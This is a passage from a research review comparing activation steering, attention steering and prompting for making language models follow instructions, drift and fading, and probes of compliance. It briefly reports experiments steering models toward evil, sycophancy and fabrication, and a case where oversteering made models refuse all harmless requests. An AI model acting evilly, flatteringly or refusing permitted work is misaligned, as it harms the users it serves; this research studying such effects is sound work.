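Some of the format instructions contain a detail that changes from prompt to prompt. A prompt may ask for two sections or five, or require the reply to end with "You cannot fail with the steps listed above." Stolfo and colleagues computed one vector for all the instructions about closing sentences, and it had little chance of working alone. The difference for prompt i has two parts:

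hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ = s + eᵢ

Here s is what all such instructions share, and eᵢ depends on the particular sentence. Averaging keeps s but mixes the different eᵢ together. At best, adding the averaged vector to a new prompt could make the model end with some set phrase, but the vector doesn't encode which phrase this prompt requires.

Increasing α cannot supply the missing sentence. Varying the strength between tokens doesn't either, because λ only changes how far the activations move, not the direction they move in.

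Stolfo and colleagues' data fit this explanation. When they plotted the differences for individual prompts, those for "no commas" and "lower case" formed tight clusters, while those for instructions to end with a particular sentence were scattered. When the prompt did not contain the closing-sentence instruction, they found no layer where steering improved compliance in any of the four models. When the prompt did contain it, they found such a layer in three of them, because the prompt supplied the sentence and the vector could reinforce the request to use it.

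JSON showed a similar pattern, although it has no variable detail, so this cannot be the only reason why a vector fails alone.

One solution is to build a separate vector for each value, as Stolfo and colleagues did for individual words and for numbers of sentences. This is practical when someone reuses a few vectors many times. It helps little with an arbitrary closing sentence, because someone would have to write the instruction and run the model on it just to compute the vector.

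Heyman and Vandeputte recalculated their results without the five types of instruction that have a variable detail. Their single-layer method alone then beat the written instruction in Phi-3, by 69.7% to 67.6%, and in Mistral-7B, by 72.6% to 63.4%. It still lost in both Gemma models. A version that acts at every layer won in three of the four:

| Compliance (%) without variable details | Phi-3 | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
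|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 67.6 | 67.8 | 63.4 | 85.4 |
| Steering alone, one layer | 69.7 | 60.7 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Steering alone, all layers | 78.8 | 77.6 | 68.7 | 78.1 |

In the three models where the all-layer version outperformed the instruction, its replies were also two to three points more coherent. These are the clearest cases of steering working better than instructing, and they involve fixed rules that a program can check and small models that follow the written instruction only about two thirds of the time. In Gemma-2-9B, which follows the instruction much more reliably, steering led to lower compliance than the instruction did and reduced coherence from 93.9 to 82.6.

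### Personality traits

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested steering on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, then rated how strongly the replies showed each trait on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering at all layers scored 92.5 against 91.5 for prompting in Llama-3.2-3B, 96.4 against 95.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 83.9 against 71.6 in Qwen2.5-7B.

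Changing activations beat prompting by a large margin only in Qwen2.5-7B. Developers generally train chat models to avoid these traits, so a prompt that asks for them has to overcome that training. This may be why prompting left so much room for improvement in Qwen2.5-7B, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

For traits, the best training objective was usually to match the instruction's effect on activations. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the all-layer method did this so closely that, from the tenth layer onwards, its activations were more similar to those produced by the original prompt than the activations from a paraphrased prompt were. A simple intervention can therefore reproduce much of what a written request for a trait does, though the same approach worked poorly for several formatting rules.

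### Adding a topic to the reply

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had come to a much less favourable conclusion about steering a year earlier. They tested whether different methods could make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts for each layer they tested. A judge model gave every reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for relevance to the request (R) and for fluency (F), and the overall score was

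score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

with a score of 0 if any of the three was 0. A reply with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A fluent reply that talks only about the bridge and has nothing to do with the request scores 0.

Prompting scored 0.894 on average. The best steering method, which learns its vector from examples, scored 0.543, and vectors made from average differences scored 0.239. Stronger steering reduced relevance with every method. Prompting also improved much more than steering when Wu and colleagues moved from the smaller model to the larger one.

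A direction that detects a concept well may be almost useless for steering a model to produce it. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes that recognised concepts with an average AUROC of 0.940, but steering with the same directions scored only 0.098 on average.

The prompts in *AxBench* were stronger than the single instructions in IFEval because another language model wrote a short prompt for each concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) used a similar procedure. Its prompts averaged 93 tokens and scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, close to the 1.075 that Wu and colleagues had obtained with steering prompts on the same model, so the strong result for prompting did not depend on one set of prompts.

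Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer steering method later beat prompting on this benchmark, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 against 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. The overall score depends most on the lowest rating, which for prompting was the one for including the concept. On the smaller model, steering raised the average for that rating from 0.72 to 1.06, which outweighed a drop in relevance from 1.76 to 1.43. Someone who mainly wanted an answer to the original request might prefer the prompted replies.

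### Costs that the score leaves out

*AxBench* does not measure what steering does to a model's other abilities. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and Heyman and Vandeputte's steering, on the same two Gemma models. They added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall.

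On Gemma-2-9B, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method raised the rating for expressing the concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but it also caused an average loss of 0.12 across the side effects, which Yang and colleagues had put on a common scale. The method did win on *AxBench*, but that score leaves out many of the side effects that the wider test measures. Someone who needs the concept to be very prominent may still accept them, and steering allows that tradeoff because its strength is adjustable.

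Yang and colleagues also trained steering methods on English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The methods often still introduced the concept, but the replies became less fluent and less relevant to the request. A test in one language can therefore underestimate how much steering worsens replies in another.

Steering with sparse autoencoder features scored only 0.165 on average in *AxBench*, partly because of how the features were labeled. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction that researchers can use for steering and a label, which is a description usually written by a language model.

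In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor results often came from inaccurate feature descriptions. If a feature labelled "football" is really about stadiums, steering with it will produce text about stadiums, and the judge will give no points for football. They relabelled features with the tags users put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the best matches. With several of the new label sets, steering Gemma-2-9B worked about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had in the original study.

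Prompting also improved with the new labels and remained ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches and favoured common tags, so their results show what good features can do rather than how well a typical one works. They also consider prompting a rather unfair comparison because the models were trained to follow prompts, while they describe steering with features as "controlled damage".

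### Broad traits and exact wording

Steering tends to compete best with prompting when the aim is broad. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, while prompting Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. The paper's explanation is that a steering vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but is poor at supplying the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. A name in a prompt can give the model access to many facts about that person at once.

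Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same aims at three levels of detail in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* From broadest to most exact, these might be, for example, expressing enthusiasm, using celebratory emphasis, and including the word "hooray". On Gemma-2-9B, steering with average-difference vectors scored 2.76 out of 4 at the broadest level but only 0.07 at the most exact, while prompting stayed at about 3 throughout. At the broadest level, the vectors slightly beat a plain prompt for personality and language style, but not for sentiment.

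The score of 0.07 is surprising, because Stolfo and colleagues successfully used average differences to make models include particular words. The source of the vectors may explain the different results. Stolfo and colleagues took theirs from prompts that asked for the word, just before the reply began. The training data in the three-level test are pairs of answers, one with the feature and one without, and a single "hooray" may barely affect a vector built from whole answers.

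This would fit the finding in *Where Steering Signals Come From* that the best vectors come from points where the model is about to act. Nobody has compared the two sources on these tasks, so how the vectors were built may partly explain why performance collapsed when exact wording was required. Trained vectors did better, scoring 1.72 at the most exact level, but they still did far worse than a prompt that asked for the word.

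## What makes an instruction lose its influence while the model writes?

An instruction can fade, so that it has less effect on each new word as the text grows. A default behaviour, a conflicting instruction or the idea it bans can also outweigh it while it still has an effect. This competition explains many failures on short prompts, where the instruction has had no time to fade. Fading can be measured in small models, but it probably causes failures mostly when something is also competing with the instruction.

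### Instruction drift

Chatbots sometimes follow their instructions less and less as a conversation goes on, which researchers call instruction drift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and the other the assistant, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." Afterward, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the assistant answer it. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

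Averaged over 200 conversations, the score fell significantly within eight rounds. The assistant also gradually adopted the *user's* system prompt, which it had never seen but could infer from the user's messages. Something besides fading may therefore have contributed to the drift, although Li and colleagues concluded that the user's prompt had not caused it, based on a run without that prompt.

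LLaMA2 dates from 2023, and later studies differ on how serious drift is. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) used IFEval instructions to build 300 conversations, each with five user messages, and ran them on seven open models. Accuracy fell by 18.2% on average over the five turns. Xu and colleagues, as described earlier, found no measurable harm from longer conversations in 14 mostly newer models. The two studies also used different instructions and built their conversations differently, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models have overcome drift.

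Drift may also stop growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that, on rewriting tasks and on a benchmark with simulated users, models moved away from their intended behaviour and then stayed at roughly the same distance from it. Interventions could change that distance. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an instruction weakens with every turn until it has no effect.

*Rhea* (2025) attributes the loss of influence to several processes: early errors carry over into later turns, the model's own long replies outweigh the instruction, and attention shifts towards the current topic of conversation. The effect of long replies is a form of fading, whereas an earlier error that the model keeps copying competes with the instruction.

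### Measuring the fading itself

The usual explanation for fading starts from attention. If a model spread its attention evenly over all the text so far, an instruction of P tokens followed by t other tokens would receive the share

π = P / (P + t)

A 50-token instruction would get 10% of the attention in a text of 500 tokens and 1% in a text of 5,000.

Li and colleagues tracked the system prompt's share of attention in one attention head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. (A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in each layer.) The share dropped sharply between turns but stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply. If attention were spread evenly over all the tokens, the share would fall with each new one. On this measure, instructions fade over a conversation but hardly at all within a single reply. The researchers note that attention and compliance falling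 together does not prove that one causes the other.

Attention is also a poor measure of influence. Trained models often put a lot of attention on the first token or on punctuation, which carries little information about the prompt. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, therefore measured activations instead. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed both with exactly the same human-written text, and compared the activations along that text:

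Δ(t) = h(t, prompt A) − h(t, prompt B)

Because the text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts. After t tokens, the part of the difference that was consistent across texts had shrunk roughly in proportion to t^(−α). Beyond the first layers of trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, α was between about 0.55 and 0.7, so this part would be between a fifth and just over a quarter as large after 1,000 tokens as after 100.

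The difference between two unrelated sentences faded at the same rate as the difference between two sentences that varied by one word. Differences faded faster in trained models than in untrained ones, where α was between about 0.2 and 0.5. In an untrained network, later tokens absorb information about the prompt and pass it on to the tokens after them. Training weakens this process, so the fading is partly learned.

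These models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Xiang measured the rates before instruction tuning, which might change them. The text that followed the prompts was also unrelated to them, although a preliminary run with text the models wrote themselves gave similar rates.

The text a model has already written can reinforce some instructions. Once a model has written a page of French, that page makes more French likely, even if the instruction's own influence has weakened. Xiang let models write freely and trained a classifier on short stretches of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the language of the prompt with 81% to 84% accuracy, but could no longer detect a changed detail or a paraphrase. The same mechanism can presumably work against an instruction, since a paragraph that slips into English makes more English likely.

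This could make a violation sudden. In an exploratory study of Llama-3.1-70B, the model eventually broke its instruction in 21 of 26 conversations. In 20 of those the break was sharp, most often around the tenth turn. The study was small, covered one model and did not intervene on the activations, so it doesn't show what triggers the break. It does illustrate a problem with average scores, which can decline smoothly even if the model follows the instruction for a while in each conversation and then abruptly stops.

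### Giving the instruction more weight

If an instruction fails because it gets too little attention, giving it more should restore compliance. In each head, every earlier token j has a score sⱼ, and its share of the attention is

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Adding a constant c to a token's score multiplies its exp(sⱼ) by e^c. Attention steering methods differ mainly in which scores they change and by how much.

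PASTA, a method from 2023, lowers the attention score of every token outside the instruction by adding log α, where α is less than 1. With α = 0.01, each of those tokens has a hundredth of its previous weight relative to the instruction. PASTA does this only in selected attention heads, and finding them takes many test runs for each model.

SpotLight, which Venkateswaran and Contractor developed, works in every head and needs no search. It acts only when the instruction's share ψ is below a target ψ*, by adding

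log(ψ* / ψ)

to the scores of the instruction's tokens. Suppose the share is 5% and the target 10%. SpotLight doubles the instruction's weight from 5 to 10 parts, the rest of the text keeps its 95 parts, and the new share is 10/105, or about 9.5%.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, from March 2026, introduced DIRECTER, which changes the vectors behind the scores. A score comes from multiplying a query vector q, which belongs to the token that is looking back, by a key vector k, which belongs to the earlier token:

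s = q·k / √d

where d is a fixed size. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by α = 100:

k' = αk, and therefore s' = αs

The scaling makes a slightly positive score very large and a slightly negative one very low, so it exaggerates the existing differences between the instruction's tokens instead of raising all their scores equally.

Scaling this strong would often ruin the text, so DIRECTER checks every token before accepting it. Let x be the most likely next token without steering and x' the most likely one with it. DIRECTER accepts x' only if

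p(x') ≥ β p(x)

where p is the probability *without* steering and β is 0.5. If the unsteered model gives "together" a probability of 40%, a replacement needs at least 20%. When the replacement fails the test, DIRECTER halves the number of steered layers, keeping those where steering has the most effect, and tries again. In Llama-3.1-8B it goes from 32 layers to 16, then 8, and so on. If nothing passes, it uses the unsteered token.

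DIRECTER can therefore change which word the model writes when the likeliest options are almost equally probable, but it can't force a word that the model was very unlikely to write. Changing one word may still change everything that follows.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on IFEval and on GSM8K-Format, which contains school math problems that require a particular output format. "Few-shot" means adding worked examples to the prompt without changing the model's internal numbers.

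| Method | IFEval prompts fully followed (%) | GSM8K-Format: format correct (%) | GSM8K-Format: answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Few-shot | 74.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, tuned | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

DIRECTER raised IFEval accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, so a lack of skill did not cause all of the failures. On the mathematics problems, a few examples in the prompt worked just as well as DIRECTER. Examples make the prompt longer, which should weaken the written format instruction further, yet the share of correctly formatted replies rose by almost 20 percentage points. The model probably needed a clearer demonstration of the format more than extra attention to the instruction.

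Few-shot prompting helped much less on IFEval, where the instructions vary from prompt to prompt, and it lowered two of the three scores on LIFBench, which uses long inputs. An instruction's influence should fade most on long inputs, so restoring its weight should help most there. DIRECTER gained 10.8 points on questions about multiple documents, but only 1.0 on long lists and 1.4 on single documents.

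### Oversteering

Plain SpotLight got the format right in 98.8% of the mathematics problems, but its share of correct answers fell from 82.7% to 38.0%. This is oversteering, because attention that goes to the instruction is no longer available for the problem. Much of the drop came from setting the instruction's target share of attention at 30%. The DIRECTER researchers describe this as the official value, but Venkateswaran and Contractor used 10% in their own experiments. At 10%, SpotLight answered 78.7% of the problems correctly.

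The scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable, because their baselines for the same model are very different. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed 42% of IFEval prompts in the SpotLight paper and 73.5% in the DIRECTER paper. Both papers used a model to rewrite the prompts so that the task was separate from the instructions, but they used different models.

Oversteering can also make a model fail at its task while its text stays fluent. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) asked a model to define art in a sad tone. With SpotLight's target at 20%, the model gave a definition in a sad tone. At 40%, it described its sadness and never defined art. Venkateswaran and Contractor used PASTA to steer models towards an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and two of the models then refused all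 the harmless requests as well.

The acceptance rule helps with this problem. In the DIRECTER experiments, adding the rule to PASTA and SpotLight improved both methods, and removing it from DIRECTER made accuracy fall steeply as the number of steered layers grew. The right amount of extra weight evidently changes from token to token, much as Heyman and Vandeputte found for steering vectors.

### Why a successful boost does not prove fading

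Extra attention can also help an instruction that hasn't faded. Guardieiro and colleagues describe instruction following as a contest between rules that come from the instruction and rules that come from the rest of the prompt. Suppose that m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some point, all with equal weight. If a method adds B to the scores of the instruction rules, their combined share becomes

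m e^B / (m e^B + k)

With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and no boost, the instruction's share is 10%. A boost of B = 2.2 multiplies its weight by about nine and brings the share to 50%. The formula gives the same result whether the nine competing rules were there from the start or accumulated over a long conversation, so we cannot tell from a successful boost which happened.

Their own method, InstABoost, adds the same B in every head and layer. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the success rate from 69.3% to 88.0% for instructions to express an emotion, and from 86.0% to 92.5% for instructions to adopt a persona. The prompts contained only an instruction and a question, so the instruction had little text over which to lose influence.

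A better test is to vary how the boost changes with length. Xiang added s·log(n/P) to the scores of the prompt's tokens, where n is the length of the text so far and P is the length of the prompt. This multiplies their weight by (n/P)^s. The factor is close to 1 at the start of the text. With s = 0.5, it reaches 10 for a 20-token prompt in a text of 2,000 tokens. With s = 1, the boost exactly cancels the dilution that would occur if attention were spread evenly over all tokens.

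In Pythia-160m, the boost slowed the fading. At s = 0.5, α in the last measured layer fell from 0.65 to 0.48, while an equally strong boost to other text left it at 0.63. The boost also improved compliance in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had a system prompt to answer only in French and had to write 2,048 tokens. The share of replies that stayed in French throughout rose from 31% to 94%. Some of this text was filler that the model wrote after its story had ended, because the test did not let it stop.

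A boost that grows with the text did not clearly beat a constant one of the same average strength, though it should have if fading were the main cause. In eight-turn conversations with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 78% stayed in French without a boost. At two strengths, the growing boost raised this to 84% and 91%, and the constant boost to 84% and 88%. With only 32 conversations per condition, these differences could be chance, so they give no reason to think the boost works by undoing the effect of length.

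The DIRECTER paper reports another control, which scaled random tokens of the prompt instead of the instruction. Average accuracy on IFEval was 77.5% without steering, 79.2% with random tokens and 81.8% with DIRECTER. About two fifths of DIRECTER's gain may therefore not depend on scaling the instruction in particular, although the random-token result varied by about a point between runs.

Repeating an instruction is a simpler remedy, but why it helps is equally unclear. When Venkateswaran and Contractor repeated the instructions at every turn, the drop in accuracy shrank from about 20% to about 5%. Repetition puts a copy of the instruction near the reply, which would counter fading, but it also makes the instruction more recent than anything that contradicts it.

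### When two instructions conflict

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied competition between instructions directly by giving Llama-3.1-8B contradictory ones. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five. The model should follow the system prompt, which has the higher rank. For comparison, other prompts put both requirements in the user's message and attributed one to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority.

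Zeng calculated how strongly attention to each instruction pushed the model towards the first token of its reply. The system prompt contributed at least as much as the user's message in only 6.5% of cases, whereas the majority's demand contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.0% of cases.

In 25.6% of the conflicts between system and user, one instruction raised the score of the chosen token while the other lowered it. The system prompt prevailed in 10.9% of these cases, so it affected the computation but usually didn't determine the result. This kind of opposition was rarer between majority and minority demands, at 16.4%, and the majority prevailed in 71.7% of those cases. (The study describes 10.9% and 71.7% as shares of all prompts, but they only make sense as shares of the cases with opposition.) These figures are based on the first token, which is a poor guide to how many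 sentences will follow, so they are weaker evidence of which instruction the full response obeys.

Zeng also trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would obey. The probes' AUROC was above 0.89, and most of the information was available by about layer 10 of 32. If the outcome is largely settled before the model starts writing, the failure cannot be caused by the instruction's influence fading during the reply.

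But a probe might reach that score without detecting any decision. If the model usually resolves conflicts about language one way and conflicts about length another, the probe could predict the result from the type of conflict alone. This possibility should be taken seriously because Heo and colleagues' probes fell to near chance on unfamiliar kinds of instruction.

Zeng's attempt to change the outcome was inconclusive. A steering vector computed from the two types of prompt shortened replies both when the system prompt asked for fewer than five words and the user for more than thirty, and when the demands were reversed, so it did not favour the system prompt. Zeng interprets this as a general strengthening of instruction following, but a vector that only shortens replies would have had the same effect. A random vector also shortened replies in one of the two arrangements.

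An instruction can also compete with the model's defaults, such as giving feedback that nobody requested, and these defaults can be strong. Rana's model was most likely to use a forbidden word when that word was the obvious answer. The reply was a single word, so the ban had no time to lose influence.

### When the banned idea competes

An instruction that bans a word also puts that word in the prompt, which works against the ban. In an IFEval example from the DIRECTER paper, the user asked for a song criticising Taylor Swift's "We Are Never Ever Getting Back Together" without the words "Taylor", "Swift" or "Together". Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B opened with the song's full title and later repeated it as a lyric. The prompt mentioned "Together" twice, once in the title and once in the ban, and the task gave the model a good reason to use it. With DIRECTER, the chorus began "We're never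 ever getting over this".

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked at how a ban affects activations when the banned idea has nothing to do with the task. The experiment asked Claude models to write out a given sentence and either to "think about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. For each token of the sentence, Lindsey compared the activation h with a vector v for the concept:

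similarity = h·v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline. On average, the similarity was higher when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. In most models, the similarity was above the baseline even when the model was told not to think about the word.

Lindsey's result differs from Ramnauth and Scassellati's white bear experiment, in which a probe gave a ban and a request almost the same score. The two studies used different models and measurements, and their instructions also differed: Ramnauth and Scassellati's concerned mentioning a topic, while Lindsey's concerned thinking about it. Lindsey's result shows that the "don't" in an instruction can change how strongly a model represents a concept. Statements such as "I don't often think about aquariums" differed much less from their positive versions, or not at all, so negative wording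 alone does not explain the effect.

The difference appeared mostly in the second half of the layers and shrank near the last ones. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation of the word returned to the baseline by the final layer, whether or not the prompt asked the model to think about the word. In the older Claude 3 models, the representation stayed above the baseline.

The next token depends on the final layer's activation, so a concept that is present in the middle layers but gone by the last one has little direct effect on which word the model writes. Lindsey describes such a representation as "silent". If the concept is still present in the last layer, as what Lindsey describes as a "motor impulse", it can raise the probability of a word the instruction banned.

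This fading happens between layers as the model computes a single token, and it helps the model follow the instruction. It is separate from the loss of an instruction's influence over a long text. The experiment also can't show whether the older models would break more bans, because copying a fixed sentence gave them no occasion to use the banned word.

Other tests suggest that the banned idea sometimes influences the model more than the ban does. Some of Rana's bans made the forbidden word more likely, as did some of Stolfo and colleagues' vectors for bans. DIRECTER gives extra weight to the whole instruction, including the banned words, so it may not help with every ban even though it worked with the song.

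### Telling fading from competition

The two explanations fit into one simplified picture. Suppose an instruction has weight w and pushes towards compliance with strength c, while everything that favours another reply pushes with strength d. The model complies as long as

w × c > d

Fading lowers the instruction's weight, w, and competition raises d. Attention steering raises w, so it can fix either kind of failure, and its success doesn't show which one occurred. A sudden violation doesn't rule out fading, because a weight that declines smoothly still crosses the threshold at a particular moment.

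More informative experiments change either fading or competition, but not both at once. If fading alone is enough to cause failure, adding neutral text between the instruction and the reply should reduce compliance. Xu and colleagues' results count against this for conversations of up to ten messages. Adding a competitor right next to the instruction tests whether competition alone is enough, and Rana's and Zeng's experiments both show frequent failures in that case.

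Varying both at once shows whether they interact. Kariyappa and Suh's experiment comes close to doing this, because Gemma followed the request for French over its English-only rule more often as the conversation grew. The picture predicts this result if distance lowers w while the request for French keeps d high. The rule may have weakened enough for the request to override it, but it was still available to the model, since Gemma could identify the conflict when asked.

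A further test would be to remove the competing influence late in a conversation. If the model started complying again without a reminder, the instruction must have kept enough influence to work unopposed. Researchers could also measure how strongly the model represents the instruction in failed and successful replies at the same distance from it, using a measure that distinguishes a ban from a mere mention. A weaker representation in the failed replies would suggest that the instruction had faded. Competition would be the better explanation if the representation was equally strong in both but the alternative was more probable in the failed replies.

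## Can a model register a request that its reply ignores?

Small open models can register what a person wants from a reply and still write something else. The clearest demonstration is in *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), which uses messages from people who have made something and want it admired rather than criticised. Heo and colleagues' study of whether models "know" when they follow instructions uses probes that predict whether a reply will comply. This doesn't show whether the model understood the instruction, because a model can understand an instruction that it is about to break.

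### Predicting whether a reply will comply

Heo and colleagues paired each of 100 tasks with all five kinds of instruction they studied, such as including certain keywords or ending with a given sentence, so a probe could not do well just by recognising the task. The AUROC on new tasks ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across four models.

A probe could reach such a score by recognising the kind of instruction. The models' success rates ranged from 14% for some kinds to 100% for others. Suppose a model has 100 prompts of an easy kind and follows 90, and 100 prompts of a hard kind and follows 20. Give every easy prompt a high score and every hard prompt a low one. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

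(90 × 80 + ½ × (90 × 10 + 20 × 80)) / (110 × 90) ≈ 0.85

This score contains no information about any individual reply. It only reflects that one kind of instruction is easier.

Heo and colleagues' description implies that they pooled the five kinds of instruction when they calculated the AUROC. If so, calculating it from their own success rates for each kind gives between 0.79 and 0.91, which is higher than the probe's score in each of the four models. If the probes had learned only which kinds are easy, that would also explain why they fell to near chance on unfamiliar kinds. The calculation doesn't prove that the probes worked this way, but it would be enough to account for their scores.

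The steering experiment is some evidence that the probes detected more than the kind of instruction. Heo and colleagues used the probe's weights as the steering direction, which automatically raises the probe's prediction of success but doesn't guarantee better replies. The success rate still rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, without a loss of quality. Random directions lowered the success rate, so the gain was not a side effect of disturbing the model. It is hard to see why a direction that only labels the kind of instruction would help a model carry it out.

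The gain is small, though, and Heo and colleagues fitted the direction on all their data, including the prompts they used to measure the improvement. A direction fitted this way can reflect quirks of those prompts, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

To find out what the direction represents, the researchers compared it with changes in a prompt's wording and changes in the difficulty of the task or the instruction. It matched the changes in wording most closely. They concluded that a model's success depends partly on how someone phrases a request, even when the meaning stays the same. The comparison used only 20 prompts with one kind of instruction, and two models, so the result is only suggestive about instructions in general. It also doesn't show whether awkward phrasing makes an instruction harder to understand or only harder to carry out.

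Such predictions are also less useful in practice than the scores suggest. A companion study, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, 2025), reports that models' internal states help somewhat in estimating whether a reply complies, but remain inadequate in more complex cases.

### Is there a general signal of compliance?

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a signal that carries over from one kind of instruction to another. They trained a separate probe for each of nine tasks, including exact word counts, JSON, a required sentiment and a formal style, and a general probe on all nine. Across three models, the separate probes averaged 71% to 76% accuracy, and the general probe 63% to 72%. A probe trained on one task usually did poorly on others, though some did better on related tasks. Like the earlier study's results on unfamiliar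 instructions, this suggests that models have no single internal signal that they are following an instruction.

Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes were also close to chance before the reply began and reached 85% to 95% once it was under way. They conclude that models monitor compliance while writing rather than planning it in advance. If that were right, Heo and colleagues' probes, which read the activations before the first word, should not have worked.

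The two results are compatible because the replies came from different sources. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected a fixed set of replies from four models and from existing texts, then had the models they were studying read them. A model that has read only the prompt cannot predict whether the next reply will be good or bad, because someone else chose it. A probe at that point must therefore perform near chance, regardless of what the model would have planned for its own reply.

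The high accuracy later on shows that activations differ between texts that comply and texts that don't. Telling them apart is closer to judging a reply than to writing one, and for some tasks a probe may need only information about the text itself. For example, it can detect broken JSON whether or not the model has registered that the prompt asked for JSON.

### Features that respond to an instruction

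A more direct way to look for a trace of the instruction is to compare activations with and without it. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with sparse autoencoder features. It counts how often each feature is off for a plain prompt but comes on when an instruction is added, such as one to translate a sentence into French.

The researchers wrote each instruction in six ways, some in other languages, because a vector from a single wording barely worked when they rephrased the instruction. Features that respond to all six are more likely to represent the request than its wording. They then removed the instruction to translate, added the 15 most responsive features to the activation of the prompt's last token, and checked whether the model would still translate.

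Steering with a single feature that responded strongly to words like "translate" and "French" never produced a translation. Results stayed near zero with fewer than five features, were best with about 15, and got worse as the number approached 30. The model therefore seems to represent an instruction with a group of features, and a fitting label is little evidence that one feature alone can make the model follow the instruction.

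With 15 features, the models fully followed the instruction only about 30% of the time. He and colleagues also report a looser score that is only slightly lower than the score for written instructions, but it counts replies that merely contain words from the instruction. One such reply to an English sentence began "French Translation:" and then asked, in English, for a translation into French. Another was supposed to include the word "Sunday" and asked for more information in order "To Include Sunday in text". These replies mention the instruction without carrying it out, much as some of Stolfo and colleagues' vectors for a ban promoted the topic of the ban.

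### A wish for recognition

SAIF shows that instructions leave recognisable traces, but not that these traces are present when a reply fails to follow the instruction. Kwon tested whether they are, using people's wishes about how a model should respond. For example, someone who shares a finished project may want the model to recognise it as an achievement or to criticise it. A model that suggests improvements to everyone will disappoint the people who wanted recognition.

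The messages come in pairs that share an ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," and differ only in the sentence before it. One person writes, "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." The other writes, "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish." Kwon wrote eight versions of each wish and used them with 60 objects to make 120 messages.

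The probe read the activation just before the reply. Both messages in a pair have the same tokens there, so the activations can differ only because attention has carried information forward from the earlier sentence. But that information could simply be the word "proud" or "flaws". To rule this out, Kwon trained the probe on seven of the eight pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until every pair had been tested.

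As a baseline, Kwon ran the same test with a classifier given only each message's word counts. It was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, because the vocabulary of seven pairs of wordings doesn't help classify the eighth. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right 100% of the time at layer 24 of 36. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels never exceeded 61%, so the perfect score did not come from fitting a flexible classifier to few examples.

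The probe was weaker in early layers, scoring 74% in layer 6 and 94% in layer 18. When Kwon deliberately let the two wishes use distinctive words and held out no wordings, the probe scored 100% even in layer 6. We would expect this if early layers mostly carry the words themselves and later layers represent something that different wordings have in common.

Kwon repeated the test on five more models from Alibaba, Mistral, Microsoft and Meta, with up to 14 billion parameters. The probe reached 100% on all five, while the word-count baseline stayed at 46%. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the probe reached 99%.

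### What the probe might be reading

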